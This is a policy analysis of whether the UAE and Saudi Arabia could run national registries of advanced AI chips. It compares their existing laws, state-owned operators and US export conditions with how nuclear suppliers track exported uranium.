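Researchers have mostly proposed chip registries as tools for export control or for an international agreement on AI, not for a single host state. Fist and Grunewald suggested one of the first in 2023. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a registry in which holders would have to report possession, transfer and decommissioning of chips. These reports are enough to reconstruct who holds which chips.

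*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger. Auditors could use the ledger to detect diversion and work out who was responsible. Manufacturers could give each chip a unique physical identifier. To protect individuals' privacy, the registry might track only certain chips or large quantities.

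A ledger like this suits a state that can follow chips from the factory. The UAE and Saudi Arabia do not make advanced AI chips and already have tens of thousands, so they would have to start by counting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a sequence that would work for them, in which holders declare their chips, inspectors check the declarations, and cameras or technology on the chips then confirm that none have left.

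Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. The supply chain for chips is narrow, and a search for a single very large building could miss a project because developers can increasingly train one model across many sites. Distributed training does not help an evader much against a chip registry. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* explains that it is less efficient and so needs more chips in total, which the evader would have to smuggle or manufacture. But this argument assumes a registry that covers a large share of the world's chips, and a developer could avoid an Emirati registry by using chips in another country.

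*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes much further. Owners would keep their chips but would have to house them in monitored facilities. Clusters with less computing power than 1,000 H100s would have to move into a manageable number of shared sites. A registry alone requires none of this, although such a treaty would be hard to enforce without one.

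The main practical constraint is inspectors' time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The labor is less of a problem in the Gulf than in the United States or China, since a few large campuses will contain most of the chips.

A detailed registry would also be dangerous if it leaked. *AI Model Registries* (2024) warns that disclosing the location of computing hardware could make data centers targets for attack, sabotage or espionage. The risk of attack is serious for countries within range of Iranian missiles. The authority could reduce it by publishing only national totals and storing serial numbers separately from site addresses. The paper adds that AI companies may resist registration because keeping their hardware use private gives them a commercial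 advantage.

### The UAE's strategic goods law

The closest thing to a registry law in either country is the UAE's *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation*. It covers a list of sensitive goods and applies throughout the country, including the free zones, where many foreign companies operate under separate commercial rules. Anyone who imports, exports, transships or brokers a listed item needs a permit. Owning or using one does not require a permit, so the law covers the movement of goods but does not require holders to report what they have.

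The schedule also probably does not cover the newest AI chips. The UAE belongs to none of the multilateral export control groups but follows their lists, according to the International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*. The United States controls AI chips mainly under two entries of its own, 3A090 and 4A090. The UAE Cabinet's *Schedule of Goods Subject to Control and Non-Proliferation* (2025) uses the same numbering system but contains neither entry.

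The schedule lists powerful computers, but it measures their power by 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation and very little for AI. A computer needs a permit if its "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 29. This is the number of 64-bit operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by 0.9 or 0.3 depending on the type of processor. By Nvidia's figures, an H100 performs at least 34 trillion of these operations per second, so a server with eight of them scores about 82 even with the lower multiplier. Nvidia gave up most of this 64-bit performance in the GB300 to make room for AI arithmetic. Eight of its GPUs together perform only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second and score no more than 9. A full rack of 72 might exceed the limit, depending on how officials treated its linked processors.

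The UAE may therefore already require a permit to import a server full of H100s, but not to import a server with the same number of much more powerful AI chips. If so, the state has some record of H100 imports but a less complete record of imports of their successors.

The schedule also includes "neural network integrated circuits" without defining them. An official could read this phrase to cover any AI chip, but the usual reading is probably narrower, because the US control list has the same entry and BIS still wrote new entries for AI chips.

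The UAE government could fix this quickly, because *Cabinet Resolution No. (156) of 2025* lets the foreign minister add goods to the schedule without a new law. The UAE has already added a national category that isn't on the international lists, for armored and other special-purpose vehicles.

The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (97) of 2024* (2024) would produce much of what a registry needs if the minister added AI chips to the control list. A permit lasts at most 60 days, so the authority would review imports more or less shipment by shipment. A permit holder needs new authorization to hand a listed item to anyone else, which would apply to a sale like the one to the bank. Inspectors can audit documents and examine and test goods. Many of their procedures concern shipping containers, but the regulation also provides for entering a facility and summoning its manager.

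Several gaps would remain. Chips already in the country would have no import permit. Permit holders must keep their records for only five years after a permit expires, and some chips will last longer. No one would have to report a failed chip. The law lets the authority ask a permit holder for information about the permit and its use, and officials might be able to use this power to demand a current count, but the law does not schedule regular counts.

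Companies that break the permit rules or lie in an application face fines of up to 2 million dirhams, or about $545,000, which is less than the price of one rack of GB300s. The fine for poor recordkeeping is at most 200,000 dirhams, or about $54,000, though the authority can double its administrative fine for a repeat violation. The heavier penalties are confiscation of the goods after a conviction, closure of the company and prison for the people involved.

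The Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation (EOCN) enforces the law. The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (15) of 2022* calls the office "independent" but attaches it to the Foreign Ministry, which provides part of its budget. The office already prepares the UAE's yearly declaration of chemical imports and exports under the Chemical Weapons Convention and supervises visits by international inspectors. This gives it the most relevant experience of the UAE bodies that might run a chip registry.

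### Data center permits and AI bodies in the UAE

The permits that UAE data centers need mainly cover the buildings. Afridi & Angell's *The Rise of Data Centres* (2026) lists permitted land use, cooling, noise and power among the main considerations, along with approvals from free zones and master developers. Federal, free-zone and sector rules overlap, according to BCLP's *The Gulf Data Centre Opportunity and Legal Landscape in the GCC* (2026). A registry that relied on these permits would have to collect them from many offices and would still have no count of the chips in each data center.

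*UAE data centre policy highlights AI-energy nexus* (Aguinaldo, 2025) reports that a national team attached to the energy ministry began work in February 2025 on a federal policy for regulating data centers. The team's other task was to assess data centers' effect on the energy sector. Electricity data would help a registry find large sites, but it would not show how many AI chips they hold. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, a 100-megawatt building could contain 50,000 AI chips, or none if it held only ordinary servers.

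The UAE announced a federal authority for AI and data in June 2026. It takes over the telecommunications regulator's digital government functions, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The law firm focuses mainly on whether the authority will enforce the data protection law, and it expects questions about how powers are divided between the authority and the regulator. Nothing published gives the authority the task of running a registry, though its name makes it an obvious candidate.

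The Cyber Security Council, a federal body that the Cabinet formed in 2020, develops national cybersecurity policy. It could reasonably judge G42's security controls, but it has no known power to demand chip inventories. The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, created in 2024, steers Abu Dhabi's AI policy and investment. It would fail the test of separation because its chairman also chairs G42.

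### Saudi data center rules

Saudi Arabia has a national register of data centers, though not of chips. Rules from its communications regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), took effect on January 1, 2024, and apply to all data center service providers, according to CST's *Data Center Services Regulations Document has entered into force*. Pinsent Masons' *New regulations reflect Saudi Arabia’s push to build regional data centre hub* explains that providers must register each data center, renew the registration every three years, and keep out unauthorized people.

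CST sorts data centers into four categories by scale, technical capacity and level of compliance, according to Mondaq's *Navigating the Regulatory, Financing and ESG Landscape for Data Centres*. The other duties listed in Al Tamimi & Company's *Dawn of the Data Centres* mostly protect customers, such as publishing prices in advance, offering service agreements and telling customers about liability insurance. Neither source mentions a duty to count AI chips.

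The rules would make a useful starting point, since CST already knows who runs many of the buildings and could add a question about chips to the renewal form. But a company that uses a data center only for its own work may not count as a service provider. Three years between renewals is also far too long for a chip count, because a company could install and replace a full generation of chips in that time.

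Companies that rent out computing power come under separate cloud rules. Al Tamimi & Company's *Korean IT Expansion in Saudi Arabia* says the line between a data center operator and a cloud provider is unclear, so a duty to register chips that applied to only one of them might miss some chip holders. CST can exempt companies from the requirements of one cloud registration category, and gives "mega infrastructure projects for data centers" as an example. Humain's projects might qualify for this exemption, and they are the ones a registry would most need to cover.

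The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) leads national policy on data and AI and enforces the data protection law. Like the UAE's new authority, it could plausibly keep a registry, but it has no published duty to do so. It is also close to the industry, having developed ALLaM, the Arabic language model that Humain now offers.

The proposed Global AI Hub Law, which CST put out for consultation in April 2025, could make a Saudi registry harder to complete. It would allow "data embassies", which are data centers in the kingdom where a foreign state's law governs the data. Saudi inspectors might not be able to enter them, so the kingdom would have to require chip declarations in its agreement with the foreign state.

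There is no sign of a Saudi export control list that covers advanced AI chips. Public sources also show no chip registry in either country, and no law that requires companies to tell the state how many advanced AI chips they hold. Either government may still collect these figures privately, as an owner or as a partner in talks with Washington.

### When the state owns the operator

Separation is the hardest of the six tests for both countries. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of both the president and the foreign minister, whose ministry oversees the EOCN. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is prime minister and chairs SDAIA, Humain, and the sovereign wealth fund that owns Humain. Almost any Saudi authority would therefore ultimately report to the chairman of the largest company it had to inspect.

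This closeness could plausibly help. As Humain's owner, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund can ask it for a chip count without waiting for a law. A company with dispersed private shareholders might spend years fighting a registry in court. G42's decision to scrap its Chinese hardware suggests that a state-linked company will make large changes when its leadership wants them. With only a few large operators to persuade, either government could probably have a first national count within months.

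But a registry is most valuable when it reveals a problem. Suppose an inspector finds that 500 GB300s are missing from a G42 site. Reporting it would embarrass a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser and might endanger the country's access to American chips. The inspector's superiors would have good reason to accept that the chips had failed and the paperwork had been lost. Fines would not change much either, because if the Saudi treasury fined Humain, the money would move from one part of the state to another.

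The state might also have authorized the diversion. Scher and Thiergart designed their methods for this problem, assuming that well-resourced governments would try to cheat. A registry provides almost no protection against the government that controls it, however good its database is.

Close ties between a state and its companies therefore help it collect their declarations but make it less likely to challenge them. American companies in the UAE also worry about having to give details of their hardware to officials whose colleagues run a competitor.

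Selling G42 to American investors would weaken its ties to the Emirati government. Emirati officials might then find it easier to penalize the company, but they could no longer get its records by asking the chairman. They would need a law requiring the company to declare its compute, and the UAE currently has no such law.

Either state could make a registry more credible without selling its companies. It could give the registry's head a fixed term and a separate budget, and have the office report to someone with no role at an operator, although such a person may be hard to find at the top of either government. The UAE's nuclear regulator already supervises a state-owned power company, but international inspectors also check the nuclear material. A chip registry would need a similar outside check, such as an accredited foreign auditor who chose which sites and serial numbers to examine and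 could report discrepancies without the host government's permission.

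## How nuclear suppliers kept track of material they had exported

In the nuclear trade, exporting states and host states have long kept separate accounts of the same goods. Suppliers have attached conditions to exports of uranium and reactors since the 1950s, and some still track the material decades after selling it. Most buyers also keep their own accounts, which international inspectors check.

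### From American inspectors to international ones

In the 1950s the United States began supplying reactors and nuclear fuel under agreements with individual countries. US law required each country to guarantee that it would not use the material for weapons. Each country also had to maintain safeguards, the checks meant to show that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and American inspectors had the right to visit and check. An appendix to a congressional hearing, published in the mid-1960s, includes material on these inspections.

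The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, began work in 1957 without its own safeguards system. In *Nuclear Safeguards*, Fischer (2007), a former IAEA official, writes that American policymakers disagreed in 1958 about who should safeguard exports to Western Europe. Some wanted the IAEA to do it, but the policymakers who favored Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, prevailed. They preferred Euratom because this would strengthen Western European unity. Fischer adds that other early exports were supplied under American safeguards or none at all.

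The IAEA adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961. The United States then began handing over its own inspections to the agency, with the agreement of the countries concerned. Many governments had misgivings about international inspection, and the US government generally tried to persuade them rather than force them.

After the handover, inspections still covered only what particular suppliers had provided. A country could have an American reactor under safeguards and build a second one itself with no safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, closed this gap for members without nuclear weapons by requiring safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Safeguards agreements under the treaty also commit each country to a state system of accounting and control, through which it tracks its nuclear material and reports it to the IAEA.

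### How a supplier follows its uranium

Several suppliers have also kept their own accounts of "obligated" material, which the host state has agreed to treat according to the supplier's conditions. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) publishes unusually full figures. At the end of 2023 it was tracking 238,741 tonnes of Australian-obligated material under agreements covering 43 countries and Taiwan.

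ASNO's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* (2024) explains that before the uranium leaves Australia, the receiving country agrees to place Australian obligations on it. The country must protect the uranium and keep it in peaceful use. It also needs Australia's consent to send the uranium to a third country, enrich it to 20% or more, or reprocess it (separate the plutonium and uranium in used fuel). ASNO notifies the country's nuclear authority of each shipment, and the authority confirms its arrival. According to ASNO's *Output 1.3*, authorities confirmed all 40 shipments in 2021.

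The host state then records the uranium as Australian in its own accounts. The label exists only on paper, because nobody can pick out the Australian atoms once a plant has mixed them with others. Two conventions keep the accounts consistent. Under the equivalence principle, the plant designates an equal quantity of the mixed material as Australian, and may not substitute material of lower quality. Under the proportionality principle, if a quarter of what goes into a process is Australian, a quarter of everything that comes out is counted as Australian.

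Suppose a country imports 100 tonnes of Australian natural uranium. A conversion plant mixes it with uranium from elsewhere and turns it into the chemical form needed for enrichment. The plant can designate any 100 tonnes of the result as Australian. An enrichment plant processes those 100 tonnes together with 300 tonnes from other suppliers, producing about 40 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel and 360 tonnes of depleted uranium. A quarter of each counts as Australian. A power company then uses the 10 tonnes of Australian fuel in a reactor.

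| Australian-obligated material, in tonnes (invented, rounded figures) | On arrival | After enrichment | After use in a reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Depleted uranium | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Uranium in used fuel | 0 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **99.5** |

The reactor has split the missing half tonne into lighter atoms that are useless for weapons, so Australia stops counting it. Australia does count the plutonium, which formed in the reactor after the uranium was exported.

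The host state reports these balances to ASNO every year. ASNO compares them with shipping documents and its own calculations of what plants should have lost, consumed and produced. If the host reported only 85 tonnes of depleted uranium, ASNO would ask about the other five tonnes. They might be in another country, or a clerk might have failed to record them as Australian.

The same calculation works for Australia's total exports. By the end of 2021, Australia had exported 231,226 tonnes of uranium under its agreements and was tracking 229,293 tonnes. ASNO attributes the difference of 1,933 tonnes, or 0.8%, to consumption in reactors.

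The 2023 figures probably contain a misprint. The published table gives 11.1 tonnes of separated plutonium, but the categories add up to the printed total only if the figure is 1.1. The 2021 figure of 1.5 tonnes also makes 1.1 more plausible. A real discrepancy of 10 tonnes would be alarming, because international guidelines recommend the strictest protection for as little as 2 kilograms of separated plutonium.

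Australia depends heavily on its partners' records and officials. In March 2024, a driver carrying Australian uranium to a destination abroad found a broken seal and an open container door. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) investigated with the relevant regulator and received assurances that nothing was missing. The yearly reporting also takes a lot of work. In 2023, ASNO began developing a common format with several partners, partly to automate the work later.

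As a host state, Australia also tracks material that other countries have supplied, such as fuel for its research reactor, and sends those suppliers annual reports. Some material carries obligations to more than one supplier, so a national system may have to record several sets of conditions for the same kilogram. Suppliers can choose not to attach obligations to some exports if they think IAEA safeguards are enough.

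### The 2011 audit of American material overseas

The United States has exported much more dangerous material than Australia's natural uranium, including highly enriched uranium that could be used in weapons. But it has tracked this material less closely, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO read all 27 US nuclear cooperation agreements then in force, examined export and inspection records, and visited four countries that held American material. It asked the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a current inventory by country and site, but neither agency provided one.

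The best-known figure in the report is that agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 of 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (about 7%). It comes from an exercise that began in 1992, when Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 90 days to report where exported American highly enriched uranium was and how its holders had used it. The commission's estimates agreed with those of foreign partners in 22 cases and disagreed in six. In another eight, the partner did not reply in time. The commission published its results in January 1993, and the agencies had not repeated the exercise by 2011.

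The figure therefore does not mean that 93% of the uranium had disappeared. Most of the comparisons agreed but covered little of the material, so the matches were presumably mostly for small holdings. Much of the remaining uranium was probably in Europe, because the 1993 report said a thorough check could take several more months even if Euratom agreed to take part. The percentage is also approximate, because GAO describes the 17,500 kilograms in one place as the amount exported and in another as the amount still overseas in 1993.

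The agencies had trouble producing an inventory partly because they had rarely asked for the information. Almost all the agreements required partners to report their inventories on request, but the United States compared accounts every year with only five partners, while Australia did so with all of its own. No American law or policy required the agencies to find out where the material was.

The American database recorded exports well, but it did not track what happened to the material afterward. Officials who ran it said nobody should use it to estimate current inventories. BIS's shipping records for chips have the same limitation.

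Even the annual comparisons varied greatly in detail. The report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for Euratom was a single page with one total for all 27 member states. The United States could not tell from it which European countries or sites held its plutonium, partly because of the 1958 decision to leave safeguards in Western Europe to Euratom.

The IAEA could not tell the United States which of a country's nuclear material was American, because its inspectors check the material regardless of who supplied it. The agency also keeps countries' inventories confidential unless they agree to share them.

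GAO found similar problems with security. None of the agreements gave American officials an explicit right to enter a foreign site and check its security, so they relied on the host's permission. They made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. Sites met international guidelines on 27 of those visits and fell short on 21, and the results of the other seven were unknown.

GAO recommended annual comparisons with every partner, broken down by site for weapon-usable material. The Energy and State departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally disagreed. They considered comprehensive tracking impractical and unwarranted, and pointed to IAEA safeguards as a way to account for the material. The Energy Department and the commission also objected to the cost. The State Department said hosts had never refused a request for a security visit.

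Perhaps the agencies' best argument was that partners could demand equally detailed information in return. The United States would then have to report on hundreds of sites with Australian material, while Australia would report on only a few with American material. GAO accepted that negotiators should consider reciprocity but kept its recommendations, noting that the agencies had provided no analysis of the cost and did not dispute that they lacked an inventory.

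In a later report, GAO found that the agencies still had not completed an inventory of American plutonium overseas. The report also mentions "recently identified" highly enriched uranium of American origin, which suggests that they had made some progress in tracing the uranium. But *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reports that 11 foreign sites, which together held over 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium, had gone more than 20 years without a security visit from American officials. The Energy Department cited political challenges, including access to important sites, and technical concerns.

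### Reporting to the supplier or keeping a national system

Nuclear suppliers have attached two kinds of accounting conditions to their exports. One requires the importing state to report to a supplier on the material that supplier provided. The other requires the state to account for all its nuclear material, whoever supplied it, and to let international inspectors check the accounts.

US nuclear agreements generally contain both. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made "full-scope" IAEA safeguards a condition of continued American supply to countries without nuclear weapons. These safeguards cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, including material it mined itself or bought from another supplier.

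To keep buying American fuel, a country needed a full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and under the agency's standards it had to set up a national accounting system. The government then had to collect figures from every site, resolve errors and report to the agency, whose inspectors checked the reports against the material itself. The resulting record covered far more than the American fuel, and the country could use it for its own purposes.

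Australia, for example, signed its safeguards agreement in 1974 and set up a national office to carry it out, the forerunner of today's Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO). The office issues permits to holders of nuclear material, reports to the IAEA and arranges its inspections. The IAEA gives only three hours' notice of some inspections at the country's research reactor. In 2023 its inspectors also visited a university, a uranium mine and a private company working with lasers, according to ASNO.

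But Australia built this system because it had joined the NPT, not because an American supplier required it. Most other members without nuclear weapons would also have needed one under the treaty. The 1978 law therefore probably most affected countries that had not joined the treaty or were slow to carry it out, and it gave the others another reason to comply.

Suppliers can also waive such a condition for an important customer. Australia normally sells uranium only to NPT members and requires those without nuclear weapons to have full-scope safeguards. It also requires every buyer to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. ASNO's *Australia's Uranium Export policy* explains that India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty, received an exception after a 2008 decision by the main nuclear exporting countries. In return, India separated its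 civilian and military programs and accepted IAEA safeguards on its civilian sites.

The two conditions work best together. The reports a supplier receives draw on the partner's own records, so they are only as reliable as the partner's national accounting system. This is why most US nuclear agreements require the partner to maintain a system that meets IAEA standards. The system must also record who supplied the material if it is to satisfy a supplier, although the IAEA does not require this.

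US law also requires safeguards on exported nuclear material to continue for as long as the material remains under the partner's control, even if either side ends the agreement. The July 2026 rule that changed G42's conditions contains no comparable requirement for chips G42 had already received.

The UAE has accepted such terms for nuclear trade. It was one of the 27 partners in the 2011 audit, and its agreement, like most of the others, required it to report inventories on request. Saudi Arabia was not a partner at that time.

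### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

Chips are easier to identify than uranium because each one is a separate object, usually with a serial number, and can't be blended with others. A chip ledger therefore doesn't need equivalence or proportionality. An inspector can ask to see a particular chip, whereas a uranium inspector can only check that the right amount of the right material is present. Chips also don't turn into something more dangerous, as uranium does when a reactor converts some of it to plutonium.

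AI chips lose value much faster than nuclear material. Australia's safeguards office (ASNO) calculates the cost of tracking each year's uranium exports for 200 years, and intends to keep tracking them after that. An AI chip may be out of date within about five years, so tracking it for its whole useful life should cost less. But a late report does more harm, because a company that hid a chip for a year could use up a large share of its value before anyone noticed.

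Remote access is a more serious difference. Someone who wants to misuse uranium has to move or process it, and inspectors can look for signs of either, so a perfect count of uranium is good evidence that its holder has not diverted it to weapons. A count of chips cannot rule out misuse in the same way, because people can misuse chips remotely without moving them. An exporter that copied the nuclear system exactly would still need customer records.

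The IAEA receives reports on nuclear material and sends inspectors to count it, but no international body does this for chips. When GAO criticized the American agencies for not tracking their own exports, they could reply that international inspectors were checking the same countries' nuclear material. ASNO also uses the IAEA's conclusions about each country when it assesses its partners' reports. BIS has no such inspectors to rely on if its own information about Gulf chips is incomplete. The United States could still require the UAE or Saudi Arabia to keep a national chip registry as a condition of supply, but it would have to agree with the host government on who would check the registry, or else trust that government's figures.

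## Can exporter-side conditions do the work of a national registry?

If American conditions already produce a good record of the chips in the Gulf, the UAE and Saudi Arabia may not need registries of their own. The case for this view rests on five premises:

1. The United States controls nearly all the chips that matter.
2. The reports that companies send to Washington are accurate.
3. Washington can punish breaches and is willing to do so.
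4. The duties last as long as the chips.
5. The information reaches everyone who needs it.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, has come closest to making this argument. During Trump's Gulf trip in May 2025, he said preventing diversion was important but not difficult. All anyone had to do was "send someone to a data center and count the server racks", according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. On a podcast that month, transcribed in Speak AI's *Bond crisis looming?*, he added that the Gulf states make trillions of dollars from oil and gas and have no need to smuggle chips. He later said he knew they would "honour our security agreement", as The National (2025) reported.

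Other officials agree with him. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the G42 deal had "strong security guarantees", according to The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said chip smuggling "probably gets more airtime than it should", according to Combs's *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (2026).

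All three men were talking about diversion to China, and none of them mentioned a host-state registry in these remarks. Applying their argument to registries is an inference, and it requires more of the US conditions than their original argument did.

### Which chips the conditions cover

American companies design most of the chips that Gulf buyers want, and Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, has struggled to sell in the Gulf. In 2025 it offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The Jerusalem Post reported that Huawei had completed no deals and that the Emiratis had shown no interest.

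In August 2026 Huawei bid to supply 2,008 chips to the Egyptian government, which would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips. The whole order has roughly the computing power of a few hundred top Nvidia processors, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). That is about 1% of what the United States approved for Humain in November 2025. For now, a record that left out Huawei chips would miss very little of the Gulf's computing power.

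This could change if Huawei manages to produce more chips. Chinese companies already have places to install them. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent still operate data centers in the Gulf, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent announced investments in the country in September. If any of these companies installs Chinese AI chips, those chips will not appear in US license records.

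The larger gaps concern American chips. The United States can control the sale of a chip without keeping track of it afterward.

| Chips | Regular report to BIS? | In a complete host registry? |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's, bought under license | Probably | Yes |
| G42's, delivered under license | Unclear since July 2026 | Yes |
| G42's, delivered without a license | No published duty | Yes |
| UAE government agencies' | No published duty | Only if the law includes the armed forces |
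| Exempt American companies', delivered to the UAE without a license | No published duty | Yes |
| American companies' in Saudi Arabia | Depends on each license | Yes |
| Any that arrived before the 2023 license requirement | No | Yes |
| Chinese-made | No | Yes |
| Core42's outside the UAE | Depends on the country and the license | No |

The American companies matter most because they are due to hold most of the chips. Sacks said on the podcast that American companies must own and operate at least 80% of the chips in the new Gulf data centers. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the same split in the preliminary agreement on chip exports to the UAE.

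The July 2026 exemption does not require these companies to report their chips, but they are subject to US law, and Congress could require every American cloud company to declare its chips worldwide. If the 80% share held, such a law would cover about four-fifths of the new Emirati supply without Abu Dhabi's help. It would also cover sites in Saudi Arabia, where xAI plans a 500-megawatt data center, according to Latitude Media.

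US conditions can also cover a company's chips in every country where it operates. Core42 runs GPUs in the United States and Africa and has planned sites in France and Italy, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. An Emirati registry would normally cover only chips in the UAE, but BIS could require Core42 to report its chips worldwide as a condition of further supply.

### What a rack count can prove

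Sacks is right that a missing rack is hard to hide. By his figures, Nvidia's racks of 72 chips are eight feet tall and weigh 3,600 pounds. A site with 35,000 GB300s would have about 486 racks, and an inspector who spent a minute on each could count them in about eight hours. If the company had sent 20 racks to China, the inspector would find them missing by comparing the count with Nvidia's delivery records.

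But counting racks doesn't show what is inside them. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly left dummy servers for inspectors to find. The Justice Department says "massive quantities of servers" reached China, according to the Combs article that includes Kratsios's remark.

Some AI chips come in systems much lighter than a two-ton rack. Nvidia lists its eight-chip H100 system at about 130 kilograms, which a few people could load into a van. Microsoft's first licenses for exports to the UAE were for A100s, H100s and H200s, which companies commonly install in servers of about this size.

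Counting racks cannot detect remote access, but NDTV reports that the US agreement with the UAE already included provisions to bar Chinese AI companies from using Emirati data centers remotely.

It is reasonable to argue that the Gulf governments have no motive to smuggle chips. Sacks added in March 2026 that Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centers if they were serving China. But an employee might steal chips for money, or a tenant might rent them to a Chinese company, without the government's knowledge.

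The unpublished licenses may require much more than a rack count. Chavez expected the licenses for both countries to ban Chinese technology and personnel, and to require logging, auditability and a US right of inspection. Under those terms, BIS could check Humain's reports quite thoroughly if it had enough inspectors. The published rule contains no such terms for the chips that G42 now receives without a license.

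### How the United States could punish a breach

The strongest US threat is to stop supplying chips. G42 needs hundreds of thousands more to fill its campus, and no Chinese company has yet shown that it could supply them instead. Commerce has reportedly used this leverage already, approving the November 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to honor its investment pledges, according to Just Security. So officials are willing to delay chip sales to get concessions, though in this case they sought investment.

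Servicing gives Washington some power over chips already in the Gulf, because chips and cooling systems fail and a large site needs a steady supply of parts. Nvidia says Commerce allowed it to send parts to Megaspeed while that company was under investigation, which suggests that Commerce could have refused. Without parts, a data center would lose capacity over months or years.

American control of software varies by site. According to Chavez, Amazon is due to run the cloud software at the "AI Zone" it is building with Humain, while Humain is to operate its Nvidia data centers itself. Amazon could presumably cut off customers at the AI Zone quickly if the US government ordered it to. At Humain's own sites, the chips would probably keep working with the software already installed.

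Private contracts are another means of enforcement. Chavez reports that Microsoft's security agreement with G42 sets up a joint compliance committee, meant to meet every quarter. The agreement also includes financial penalties and arbitration in London, so Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati courts. But it seems to cover only the cloud systems that Microsoft operates in G42's buildings. Stargate UAE had no comparable public agreement when Chavez wrote in October 2025.

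### Why Washington might not punish one

Stopping supply would also hurt American companies. Nvidia would lose sales, and OpenAI could lose computing power that G42 is building for it. The UAE and Saudi Arabia offered a combined $2.4 trillion in US investments before the May 2025 deals, according to NDTV, and either could slow its investments in response.

The diplomatic damage from suspending shipments could be even greater. In the Federal Register notice for the July 2026 rule, BIS cites the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, and calls the UAE the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. An official who wanted to suspend shipments over 500 missing chips would have to justify a quarrel with a wartime partner.

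Sacks's own argument for the exports makes the threat to cut off buyers less believable. He argued that the Biden administration's restrictions would "push them into the arms of China" (Alper 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to keep supplying a Gulf buyer, even one that has broken its promises. NDTV reports that other officials, in both the Trump and Biden administrations, thought the American lead was large enough for Washington to set strict terms. Huawei's small offers support their view, but US policy has since moved toward Sacks's position, at least for the UAE.

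The 2025 negotiations gave an early sign of how firm Washington might be. Saudi officials suggested installing American chips in buildings with Huawei equipment, though not Huawei AI chips. The US delegation rejected the idea, but Sacks later suggested that the American team at least evaluate it. NDTV reports that some of his colleagues took his suggestion as a technical question and others as disregard for security. The agreement did not include the Saudi proposal.

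Washington's leverage also depends on the Gulf states' other options. Goodrich, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), expected them to keep "hedging their bets" between the US and China. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) said that access to chips gives Washington leverage, but warned that badly made deals could hand control of the technology to countries whose interests only partly match America's.

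The third premise is therefore half right. The United States can punish a serious breach, and it probably would if a large shipment of chips turned up in China, because the political pressure would be intense. It is much less likely to act over late reports or a few hundred unexplained chips, which are the problems a registry ordinarily handles. This is an inference from the US government's incentives, since there is no public record of it penalizing G42 or Humain for breaking a license condition.

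### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

Some of the president's critics say his family's finances give him another reason to be lenient. Before the November 2025 approvals, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial, according to Just Security. The families of Donald Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, founded the company.

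Senator Elizabeth Warren puts the stake at 49% and says the purchase was secret. She also says the president made $263 million in connection with the deal, citing his financial disclosure. She called the July 2026 rule "corrupt". She and other Senate Democrats asked for hearings on whether the investments had influenced decisions about chips and arms sales.

Commerce gives other reasons for the rule, citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in the war with Iran. At a hearing in February, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state, had already rejected the suggestion that favors were traded. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, which reports Warren's charges, also says the rule contains no evidence that the dealings influenced Commerce's decision.

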